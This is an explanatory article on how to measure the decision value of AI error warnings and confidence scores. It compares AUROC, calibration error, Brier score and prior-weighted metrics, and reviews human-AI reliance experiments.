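The table shows the value of each signal to an informed reader per 1,000 answers, compared with the best the reader could do without it. An uncaught error still counts as a loss of 10.

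| Cost of a check | Action threshold | Signal B | Signal C | Signal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 215 | 175 | 305 |
| 1 | 10% | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| 2 | 20% | 460 | 540 | 280 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 270 | 0 |

When a check costs 5 units, half as much as an error, C is the only useful signal. Four in five of its flags mark real errors, which is enough to justify checking them. Only 28% of D's flags do, which is too few. When checks cost very little, D is the only useful signal, because its unflagged answers are so rarely wrong (2 in 650) that they can safely go unchecked.

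The three signals are worth the same in the middle row because the action threshold there equals the base rate. When the two are equal, a signal's value depends only on its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. The AUROC of a two-valued signal also depends only on that difference, so the running example makes AUROC look like a better guide to value than it generally is.

If two signals have different ROC curves with the same area underneath, the curves must cross. By Blackwell's theorem, each signal is therefore better for some decision-makers. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove a closely related result for calibrated signals, that the ROC curves cross exactly as many times as the curves that plot average loss against the action threshold. The curves for C and D cross once in each plot.

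A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily make a signal more useful either. A signal that flagged all 100 wrong answers and 252 right ones would have an AUROC of 0.86, but it would be worthless if each check cost 5 units. At that cost, C would save 270 units.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also describe an objection to AUROC by the statistician David Hand. For calibrated forecasts, AUROC amounts to an average loss over many action thresholds, but the weight on each threshold depends on the forecasts themselves. Comparing two signals by AUROC therefore means weighting the thresholds differently for each signal, even if the same people will use both.

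*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) recommends comparing whole ROC curves where possible, but acknowledges that this quickly becomes cumbersome with many models to test. For someone who knows roughly what checks and errors cost, it's easier to calculate the signal's value at those costs and ignore the rest of the curve.

Curves made from real data also have dents, where a higher risk score goes with a lower error rate. DeepSeek-R1's confidence would produce a large dent, because its most confident answers in the test described earlier were mostly wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend replacing the raw curve with its concave hull, the smallest curve without dents that lies on or above it. Pooling neighbouring scores whose error rates are in the wrong order has the same effect. According to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), one signal's hull can lie entirely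 above another's even when the raw curves cross, so comparing raw curves can miss that one signal is clearly better.

### When the person can answer too

So far, we have assumed that a check always produces the right answer at a fixed cost. Often, though, the only alternative to the AI's answer is the person's own, which might also be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) models this case mathematically. A person and an AI each answer a multiple-choice question, and the person decides which answer to submit. A correct submitted answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

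The person should use their own answer when the AI's risk of error is higher than theirs, so their own error rate is the threshold. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a threshold of 40%. In the running example, the 170 flagged answers have a 47% risk of error, so this person should override them and would get 102 right, compared with the AI's 90.

Li and Steyvers describe the AI's confidence with two bell curves, one for its right answers and one for its wrong answers. The curves are drawn on the log-odds scale, where a confidence *c* becomes ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), written logit(*c*). They have means *μ*₁ (right) and *μ*₀ (wrong) and the same standard deviation *σ*. The distance between them measures discrimination:

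*d* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ*

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *d* is 0 the curves coincide and the AUROC is 0.5. If *d* is 2 the AUROC is 0.92.

Next comes the switch point *c*\*, the AI confidence at which the AI's answer is exactly as likely to be right as the person's. Writing *h* for the person's chance of being right and *θ* for the AI's overall accuracy,

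logit(*c*\*) = (*μ*₀ + *μ*₁) / 2 + *σ*² × (logit(*h*) − logit(*θ*)) / (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the switch point is halfway between the two curves. It moves up as the person gets better, because the AI then needs higher confidence to beat them, and it moves down as the AI gets better. Above the switch point the person should submit the AI's answer, and below it their own. Their final accuracy is then

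*θ* × (1 − Φ(*r*)) + *h* × (*θ* × Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*) × Φ(*r* + *d*))

where *r* = (logit(*h*) − logit(*θ*)) / *d* − *d* / 2

The first part covers questions the AI answers correctly with confidence above the switch point. The second covers all questions where its confidence is below the switch point, which the person answers themselves and gets right with probability *h*. Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong answers that do.

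### A less accurate AI can help more

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and can choose between two AIs. The first is right 75% of the time but discriminates poorly, with *d* = 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.64. The second is right only 65% of the time but has *d* = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. Over 1,000 questions, the formula gives the following results:

- With the first AI, the person accepts 712 right answers and 218 wrong ones. They answer the other 70 questions themselves and get 42 right, for a total of 754.
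- With the second AI, they accept 563 right answers and only 65 wrong ones. They answer the other 372 themselves and get 223 right, for a total of 786.

The second AI makes 100 more mistakes, but its confidence is low on most of them, so the person can do something about those. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario.

Whether it happens depends on the person:

| Person's accuracy alone | With the 75% AI (AUROC 0.64) | With the 65% AI (AUROC 0.92) |
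|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| 60% | 75.4% | 78.6% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 92.6% |

Discrimination helps by showing people when to replace the AI's answer with a better one, so it doesn't help someone who never has a better answer. Li and Steyvers give the example of a person whose chance of being right is fixed at 1%. This person should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters and inversions disappear.

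They describe this person as performing at chance, but someone guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. In the model, this person still gains a little from discrimination. When the AI that is right 65% of the time has low enough confidence, its answer is less likely to be right than a guess, and switching to a guess then raises the final accuracy to 68.3%. That isn't enough to match the more accurate AI in this example, but it would be if that AI were right only 67% of the time.

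Li and Steyvers also let the person's confidence vary from question to question, so the person compares two changing numbers. The pattern is similar, and inversions still occur.

Developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers examined many variants of older open-weight language models, including Llama 2 and Falcon. On a reading-comprehension test, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.84, so the more accurate models usually discriminated better too. Exceptions included three Llama variants with low accuracy and high AUROC.

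### What the ideal user knows

The person in this model is an ideal user. They know how likely they are to be right, they know how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and they combine the two perfectly. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that real people don't do this and describe their results as an upper bound. (They also ran an experiment with real people, which a later section covers.)

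Because the ideal user is so well informed, the formula for final accuracy includes only *h*, *θ* and *d*, and not the AI's calibration. Making an AI more confident about everything would move both bell curves up by the same amount, and the ideal user would raise the switch point to match. A literal reader would instead compare the displayed confidence directly with their own. If the 65% AI showed more than 60% confidence beside every answer, a literal reader who is right 60% of the time would always follow it and end up at 65% accuracy, which is worse than they would have done with the AI that discriminates poorly.

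The model also assumes that the person is equally accurate on every question. In the example, they get 60% of the 372 questions they answer themselves right, even though these are the questions on which the AI's confidence is low. If those questions were also hard for people and the person got only 40% right, their total would fall from 786 to 712, which is lower than if they had always followed the AI, which is right 75% of the time. A later section covers signals that overlap with what the person already knows.

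The payoffs are also simple, since all mistakes are equally bad. Li and Steyvers note that the model can be extended to cases where some mistakes are worse than others, but accuracy is then no longer a safe measure of success. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) studies ideal decision-makers choosing between two options. When only correctness counts, information that makes them more confident in their choices is also worth more to them. When the stakes vary, one source of information can make them more consistent and more confident than another, yet give them a lower average payoff.

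The value of 630 units in the running example is an upper bound in the same sense. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve with it, compared with the best fixed action. This value can never be negative, because an ideal user can ignore the signal. A real person gains what the signal adds to their own knowledge, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. If the penalty is larger, the signal makes their decisions worse.

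*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) proves that better information can hurt a reader exactly when the curve of their expected loss against the probability of error isn't concave. An ideal reader's curve is always concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, so more information can't hurt them on average. If a reader's decision rule produces a curve that isn't concave, some additional information will make them worse off.

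For example, suppose each check adds 5 units of loss, so the correct threshold is 50%, but an informed reader starts checking at 40%. Their expected loss per answer rises steadily to 4 units as the risk approaches 40%, then jumps to 5 when they start checking. Without a signal, every answer has a 10% risk, so they accept them all and lose 1,000 units. With signal B, the 170 flagged answers have a 47% risk, so they check all of them. The checks add 850 units of loss and the missed errors add 200, for a total of 1,050. An ideal user would have ignored the flags and lost only 1,000.

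## Can a metric computed without people predict usefulness in decisions?

Anyone who knows the burden of checking and the harm from errors can calculate how useful a signal would be to an ideal user. A researcher comparing error-prediction methods usually doesn't know these, because the same method might serve doctors, programmers and students. But the researcher can average a signal's usefulness over the burdens and harms its users might face, and test whether a metric ranks signals the same way as that average.

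Schneider and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A metric is decision-aligned if, for some weighting of the possible costs, it always ranks signals in the same order as their average usefulness, including ties. Two signals that score the same on the metric must therefore be equally useful on average.

They assume a literal reader, who checks an answer whenever the displayed risk is above their action threshold *c*. They also scale the losses so that a false alarm counts as *c* and a miss counts as 1 − *c*. In the running example, a false alarm wastes 1 unit and a miss loses 9 units more than a check would have, so *c* is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

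### Why ECE and AUROC don't qualify

When people decide whether to check or accept each answer, the total loss is a sum with one term per answer. Each term depends only on that answer's score and whether the answer is wrong. Changing the risk shown beside one answer therefore changes the total by the same amount, whatever risks are shown beside the others. This is still true after averaging over many values of *c*, so a decision-aligned metric must also have this property.

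Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't predict how useful a confidence score is in a decision, because it also depends on the other answers in the same bin. Suppose a bin holds ten answers, nine of them correct, and the confidence score for one answer rises from 90% to 95%. If the other nine scores are all 90%, the change widens the bin's gap between average confidence and accuracy from 0 to 0.5 percentage points. If they are all 89%, it narrows the gap from 0.9 to 0.4 points. A person deciding whether to check that one answer sees the same score in both cases.

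The same argument rules out three other metrics that Schneider and colleagues examine: the maximum calibration error (the largest gap in any bin), the area under the retention curve (another name for AURC), and an error-detection score, which is the AUROC of a model's uncertainty about its own predictions. For the last two, the effect of changing an output's score depends on which other outputs it passes in the ranking.

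The running example shows that signals with the same ECE or the same AUROC can differ in usefulness. Relabelled B has the same ECE as signal A and the same AUROC as the original B, but of the three, only relabelled B helps a literal reader with a threshold of 10%.

The proof shows that these metrics can't always get the order right. How often they get it wrong is an empirical question.

### Metrics that average over costs

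The Brier score does qualify. Take a wrong answer with a displayed risk of *f*. Readers whose threshold is *f* or higher will accept it and lose 1 − *c*. For a right answer, readers whose threshold is below *f* will check it and lose *c*. Adding up these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with a constant weight of 2, gives

wrong answer: 2 × ∫ from *f* to 1 of (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *f*)²

right answer: 2 × ∫ from 0 to *f* of *c* d*c* = *f*²

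The Brier score averages squared errors, which is equivalent to averaging the loss from decisions with equal weight on every decision threshold. Other proper scoring rules average the same loss with different weights on the thresholds.

Log loss, for example, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the signal gave to the actual outcome. It weights each threshold *c* by 1 / (*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so thresholds between 0.1% and 1% together get slightly more weight than all those between 10% and 50%. Accuracy, here the share of outputs that the signal puts on the correct side of 50%, also qualifies, but all its weight is on a threshold of exactly 50%.

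Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. That seems fair for log loss, which emphasises people who should check nearly everything or nearly nothing whatever the signal shows, and for accuracy, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. The label is harsher on the Brier score, since equal weights are a natural choice for somebody who doesn't know how bad a check is compared with an error. Still, half the Brier score's weight falls on people for whom a check is more than half as bad as an error, and in medicine, for instance, there may be few such people.

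### Choosing the weights openly

They instead choose a plausible weighting, state it, and use the average loss as the metric, which they call a prior-weighted utility metric. For yes/no decisions they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which weights each decision threshold *c* in proportion to *c*(1 − *c*)⁹. The weight peaks at a threshold of 10%, and 90% of it lies between 3.3% and 36.4%. At those two thresholds, a miss is 29 and 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively.

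The table applies it to signals from the running example. Lower is better for all three metrics.

| Signal | Risk shown (flagged / unflagged) | Log loss | Brier score | Prior-weighted metric | Value to literal reader with 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0 |
| B | 5% / 1% | 0.345 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0 |
| B, relabelled | 47% / 2.4% | 0.212 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 630 |
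| B, exaggerated | 100% / 9% | infinite | 0.113 | 0.038 | 630 |

The weights matter most for the exaggerated signal. Log loss gives it an infinite penalty for showing 100% risk beside 90 correct answers, and the Brier score also ranks it last. The prior-weighted metric ranks it second because only 1% of its weight falls on thresholds above 47%, where the 100% label would make people check flagged answers they shouldn't. Most of the remaining penalty comes from thresholds between 2.4% and 9%, where the exaggerated labels make people check everything.

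### How well the metrics did on real data

Schneider and colleagues trained ten kinds of classifier on each of five standard datasets, then ranked the classifiers by each metric and by the cost of the decisions they led to. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of classifier pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree (the paper mistakenly says 80%). The table gives the median over 100 repeats for yes/no decisions.

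| Dataset | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AURC | Error-detection AUROC | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

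The prior-weighted metric did best on every dataset, but it had an advantage because the researchers drew the costs from the same Beta distribution that defines the metric. When they moved the peak of the cost distribution from 10% to 20%, 50% and then 90% without changing the metric, its agreement fell somewhat but stayed among the highest.

Log loss and the Brier score weren't far behind. The error-detection AUROC was the most erratic: it came second on the bank data but misordered about 69% of the pairs of mushroom classifiers. This is a reason not to rely on it alone, though these classifiers differed in accuracy as well as in how well they predicted their own errors. A comparison of several signals for the same AI would hold accuracy fixed.

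A more realistic test used forecasts of a Belgian wind farm's output to decide how much electricity to sell a day ahead, with real prices from December 2024. A seller who is too unsure of the forecast does better not to bid. Two prior-weighted metrics each reached a tau of 0.16, compared with −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for ECE. A tau of 0.16 means that only 58% of pairs agreed, and tau ranged from below −0.1 to about 0.4 across resampled days, though the paper describes the alignment as stable and positive. In two lending tasks, where the stakes varied by borrower, the prior-weighted metric designed for the task came first in one and second in the other.

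The paper recommends reporting the usual metrics alongside at least two prior-weighted ones for different kinds of decisions, and stating the weights.

### Decision curves

An average over costs hides which users a signal suits. Medical researchers can plot usefulness against the threshold instead, using a method called decision curve analysis that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006. For *n* outputs and a threshold *t*, the curve shows

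net benefit = hits / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last fraction is the weight of a false alarm relative to a hit. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one hit. In the running example, the net benefit of checking the flagged answers is 0.08 − 0.09 / 9 = 0.07, which is as good as catching 70 errors per 1,000 answers with no false alarms. Each caught error saves 9 units, so the total saving is 630 units per 1,000 answers, the same figure as before.

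The plot also has lines for checking everything and checking nothing, so it shows where a signal is worse than no signal. Someone with a threshold of 60% who saw the exaggerated labels would check the 170 answers marked 100%. Their net benefit would be 0.08 − 0.09 × 1.5 = −0.055, so they would do better to ignore the labels.

Decision curves and prior-weighted metrics use the same information, since net benefit at threshold *t* is the error rate minus average cost/(1 − *t*). The curve lets each user look up their own threshold, but it doesn't give a benchmark a single winner when two curves cross. A prior-weighted metric always gives a ranking, but someone has to justify the weights.

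### What AUROC assumes about people

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised the objection described earlier, that AUROC weights the action thresholds differently for each signal. Hand's replacement, the H measure, applies the same weights to every signal. According to *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), Hand proposed a Beta(2, 2) weighting, which peaks at 50%, for cases where nothing is known about the costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, later proposed a weighting that peaks at the base rate, which is 10% in the running example, to suit data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

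Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended AUROC. Much of the disagreement comes down to how people decide when to act. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, worked out which metric follows from each way of deciding if all costs get equal weight:

- People who compare the displayed probability with their own cost threshold, as a literal reader does, lose an amount given by the Brier score.
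- People who find the best cut-off for their costs, as an informed reader does, lose an amount called the refinement loss, which is the Brier score without its calibration term.
- People who act on a share of cases set in advance, whatever the scores, lose an amount that depends on AUROC.

An editor with time for 100 checks a day is in the last situation. If they check the riskiest answers first, choose at random among ties, and the number of checks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, they would find on average 81.5 of the 100 errors with signal B, 50 with signal A and 95 with a perfect signal. This average increases linearly with AUROC, so AUROC ranks signals correctly for such people. The proof against AUROC doesn't apply to them because whether they check an answer depends on all the other answers' scores.

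But few editors are equally likely to check 10 answers or 990. Signals B, C and D from the previous section all have an AUROC of 0.85, yet an editor who checked exactly 100 answers would find about 47 errors with B, 72 with C and 28 with D. Schneider and colleagues therefore propose a separate metric for choosing a fixed number of cases, with weights that peak at the top 1%. It ranked the classifiers perfectly on the mushroom data, where log loss had a tau of −0.24. On the ionosphere data, however, its tau was −0.11, and no other metric had a tau above 0.02.

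### Guarantees for people who trust the number

Other researchers have instead tried to revise calibration error so that it measures how much a person could lose by taking a miscalibrated signal at face value. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) equates one version of this loss with the payoff the person would gain if the signal were calibrated. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* defines the calibration decision loss as the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

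The calibration decision loss always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. Signal B has an ECE of 0.083, so its loss is between 0.007 and 0.17. In the running example, relabelling B gains a literal reader 630 units per 1,000 answers, or 0.063 per answer once the payoffs are scaled to a range of 1, so B's calibration decision loss is at least 0.063. The loss in a particular decision can be much smaller than the ECE suggests. For example, the forecasts of 40% and 60% that really meant 20% and 80% have an ECE of 0.2, but somebody who acts above 50% loses nothing by taking them literally.

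*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a weaker requirement than calibration. A forecast has low U-calibration error if no reader who takes it at face value would do much better by using the overall rate every time. Forecasts of 25% on days when it never rains and 75% on days when it always rains are badly calibrated, but their U-calibration error is 0 because no such reader would do better with the overall rate. The paper also shows that a forecaster who optimises only one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low U-calibration error.

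A third measure, decision calibration, is for forecasts over many possible labels. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) points out that most people choose among only a few actions, and argues that forecasts calibrated for their decisions give them guarantees similar to those of full calibration.

The worst case over all decisions is hard to measure. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a perfectly calibrated signal with scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample every score is different, so each has only one outcome and, in hindsight, should have been 0 or 1. The measured calibration decision loss is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, even though the true loss is 0. They propose a measure for people who round the score before acting on it, which puts enough answers in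 each group to estimate how often they are wrong. Someone who treats 71% and 72% as the same number loses little and gets a guarantee that a developer can test.

A developer can use these measures to detect that a signal's labels might do harm, but not to identify a useful signal. Signal A helps nobody, yet it has no calibration decision loss and no U-calibration error, because the 10% it reports is correct.

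### Prediction sets

An AI can also express doubt by giving a set of possible answers, which can be built with a method called conformal prediction. For example, a program for diagnosing skin conditions might return three possible diagnoses, using a procedure whose sets include the right one at least 95% of the time. The percentage of sets that include the right answer is called coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage in a risk–coverage curve.

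*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* argues that the coverage guarantee is only indirectly relevant to decisions. The guarantee holds on average over all patients, so the sets can include the right diagnosis more often for some groups than for others. Some applied papers nevertheless describe it as a measure of uncertainty about an individual patient. The set also doesn't show which of the three diagnoses is most likely. An informed reader would want to know how often each diagnosis was right when the program returned this particular set, which can't be worked out from the 95% figure.

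There is one best way to use a calibrated probability if you have no other information, but there is no such obvious way to use a prediction set. A doctor might form an opinion first and check whether it is in the set, consider only the diagnoses in the set, or use the set to rule out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous. Suppose three conditions have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% prediction set contains only the last two. Someone who divides the 95% between them in proportion to their priors gets 63% and 32%, while someone who treats them as equally likely gets 50% each.

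The paper cites work by Kiyani and colleagues showing that someone who wants the best worst-case result, and knows only the set and its coverage, should choose the action whose worst outcome across the diagnoses in the set is least bad. For less cautious people, the paper suggests reversing the usual priorities by first requiring that the sets be useful enough and then making coverage as high as possible.

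### The reader built into the metric

The prior-weighted metric gives signal B a score of 0.076 and signal A a better score of 0.072. A benchmark that used it would rank A, which is useless to every reader, above B, which an informed reader could use to save 630 units. This ranking is correct for a reader who takes the signals' numbers literally, because B's low numbers would mislead them. But a developer who chose A for its better score would discard information in B that relabelling could make useful.

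Using an informed reader instead would solve this problem, because the refinement loss is 0.062 for all three versions of B and 0.090 for A. But this approach would also imply that B's original labels are harmless, when a person seeing the interface for the first time has no record of past errors to use to correct them.

A general benchmark has to assume some kind of reader, and there is a good case for assuming one who takes scores literally, because different people will learn different things about a signal but all see the same number. Developers with suitable past data can also avoid the penalty for misleading labels by relabelling their scores before submitting them. A benchmark could report results before and after relabelling, using separate data to fit the new labels. A large difference would show that the signal contains useful information even though its original numbers are misleading.

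Schneider and colleagues tested no people, so their results show how well metrics predict the performance of a decision rule run by a computer. Unlike a person, the rule doesn't misunderstand percentages or get tired of warnings, and it has no knowledge of the subject. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that a score can be calibrated given the information the AI has and still mislead a doctor who has also talked to the patient. If the doctor's own information is better, trusting the score instead will make the decision worse.

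A benchmark could still work if people waste some of a signal's value, since it only has to rank signals correctly. If people wasted the same fraction of every signal's value, the ranking wouldn't change. But the fraction may depend on the labels. Suppose someone ignores every warning below 50%. The accurately relabelled version of B shows 47% beside the flagged answers, so they would check nothing. The exaggerated version shows 100%, so they would gain the full 630 units. The prior-weighted metric ranks the accurate version higher.

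## How can an experiment show that a warning helped?

To find out whether people check an answer marked "47% risk" or ignore the warning, researchers have to show them the marked answer and see what they do. What the experiment can prove depends largely on what the researchers compare the warning with.

### What to compare

An experiment can show what warnings add by comparing people who see the AI's answers with warnings to people who see the answers without warnings. Including a group that works without the AI also shows what the answers contribute. If a study compares only people working alone with people who get both answers and warnings, a good AI can make a useless warning look helpful.

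Two artificial signals help explain the result. One flags as many answers as the real signal but chooses them at random, so any benefit comes from prompting people to check. The other is perfect: it flags every error and nothing else. If people given the perfect signal still accept many wrong answers, the problem is how they respond to flags, which a better detector won't fix.

The table shows what would happen in the running example if somebody checked exactly the flagged answers.

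| Signal | Checks | Errors fixed | Final accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Random | 170 | 17 | 91.7% | 1,000 |
| Real | 170 | 80 | 98% | 370 |
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 |

The random flags raise accuracy by 1.7 points but leave no one better off, because the burden of making 170 checks exactly offsets the benefit of fixing 17 errors. Researchers who measured only accuracy and had no random-flag control would attribute those 1.7 points to the warning.

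Lai and Tan used a control of this kind when they asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, as Guo, Wu and colleagues describe in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). People who saw the AI's verdict with a random heatmap did better than those who saw only the verdict, but worse than those who saw it with a real heatmap. Without the random heatmap, the whole improvement would have appeared to come from the information in the real one.

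### What to measure

Final accuracy is the easiest outcome to report, but it doesn't measure effort. Someone who checked all 1,000 answers would reach 100% accuracy but be no better off than someone who checked none. Researchers therefore need to record how many checks people make and how long the checks take, then combine these with the harm from the remaining errors.

Researchers often also want to know how the advice changed people's minds, so they record the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 photographs of children's eardrums. They then diagnosed them again with advice from a fictitious AI, which was right about 18 of the photographs.

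| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 411 | 44 |
| Wrong | Right | 746 | 784 |
| Right | Wrong | 174 | 148 |
| Right | Right | 284 | 2,848 |

(These counts give a final accuracy of 70%, although the paper reports 75%.)

The traditional measure of over-reliance counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice. There were 585 such cases here, but in 411 of them the participant was already wrong before seeing the advice. There were 1,030 cases of under-reliance, meaning a wrong final answer despite right advice.

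In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that use only the cases where the advice could have made a difference. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. Here it is 784 / (784 + 746) = 51%.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice. Here it is 148 / (148 + 174) = 46%.

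Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, give names to the corresponding failures. Automation bias is giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and conservatism bias is keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right. A later paper by the same group, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues' *Under what influence* (2026), measures each as an odds ratio:

bias = [*a* / (*N* − *a*)] / [*b* / (*N* − *b*)]

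For automation bias, *a* is the number of right answers people gave up after wrong advice (174), *b* is the number they kept (148), and *N* is the total number of answers (5,439). The result is 1.2. For conservatism bias, *a* is 746 and *b* is 784, which gives 0.9. A value above 1 means the harmful response was more common than the helpful one.

Campagner and colleagues prefer this to RSR partly because it uses all the answers, which they say can make the estimate more precise. That seems doubtful, because none of the other 5,117 answers involved a participant who was right and received wrong advice, so they can't show what people do in that situation.

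Combining everything into one score creates other problems. The same group has a score for appropriate reliance that counts agreement on a right answer only if the person's confidence rises. A doctor who was already certain can't become more confident, so a good decision doesn't count. The score also seems hard to reproduce. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini) reports 0.17 for 21 readers of heart traces, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52 for the same readers.

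There is little agreement on which measure to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 9 relative self-reliance (RSR).

### More reliance, same accuracy

Imagine that people disagree with an AI on 40 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 20 of them, and the people are right on the other 20. The table compares what people might do with no warning and with each of two different warnings.

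| | No warning | Warning that makes people cautious | Warning that separates errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Followed the AI overall | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Right final answers | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The cautious warning halves reliance and raises RSR from 50% to 75%, but people get no more questions right. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would call it a success. The warning that separates the AI's errors from its correct answers leaves overall reliance unchanged, but people get ten more questions right.

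Real interventions often have the same effect as the cautious warning, or the opposite one. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples had the opposite effect, raising RAIR and lowering RSR.

Even a rise in appropriate reliance doesn't show that people have become better at spotting errors. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often can raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but made people no better at telling right advice from wrong.

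### The best that anyone could have done

Guo and colleagues compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. When a participant and the AI disagree, the ideal decision-maker chooses the answer that is more likely to be right, or the one with the better expected payoff if some errors are worse than others.

For example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and a detector flags 40 of the AI's answers. The AI is right on 8 of the 40 flagged questions and 48 of the 60 unflagged ones.

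| Decision-maker | Times they chose the AI's answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, without flags | 100 | 56 |
| Ideal, with flags | 60 | 80 |
| Actual participants | 80 | 62 |
| Ideal with flags, but required to choose the AI's answer 80 times | 80 | 68 |

The flags could have added 24 right answers, and the participants gained 6 of them. The last row makes it possible to divide up the other 18:

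reliance loss = (80 − 68) / 24 = 50%

discrimination loss = (68 − 62) / 24 = 25%

The participants lost 12 right answers by following the AI too often overall (the reliance loss). They lost another 6 by accepting some flagged answers while rejecting some unflagged ones (the discrimination loss). Telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce the reliance loss, and a clearer signal might reduce the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues admit, though, that a change aimed at one will probably affect the other.

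In this example the flags are the only clue to which answer is right, but people can usually also learn something from the question itself. The warning's value should then be calculated with the formula from Guo, Hartline and colleagues' *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). It is the best payoff with all the information, including the warning, minus the best payoff with everything except the warning.

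This method avoids blaming people for sensible decisions that turn out badly. In the running example, the usual definition counts all 20 errors among the unflagged answers as over-reliance, even though checking those answers wouldn't be worthwhile. Campagner and colleagues object that the ideal rate of following the AI doesn't measure whether people reject its wrong advice. They are right about the rate alone, but the discrimination loss does measure this.

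The ideal is hard to estimate in practice. If every case is a different piece of text, an ideal decision-maker that treats the experimental data as the whole truth can look up who was right each time, which makes its performance unrealistically good. Guo and colleagues use this performance as an upper bound. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases, so that the ideal decision-maker knows only how often each side is right within a group.

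### When finding no effect means little

Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain very little from choosing between its answers and theirs. People were therefore unlikely to outperform the AI, whatever explanation they saw.

If checking takes so little effort that an ideal user would check everything anyway, we can't learn how people use warnings from an experiment that finds no benefit from them.

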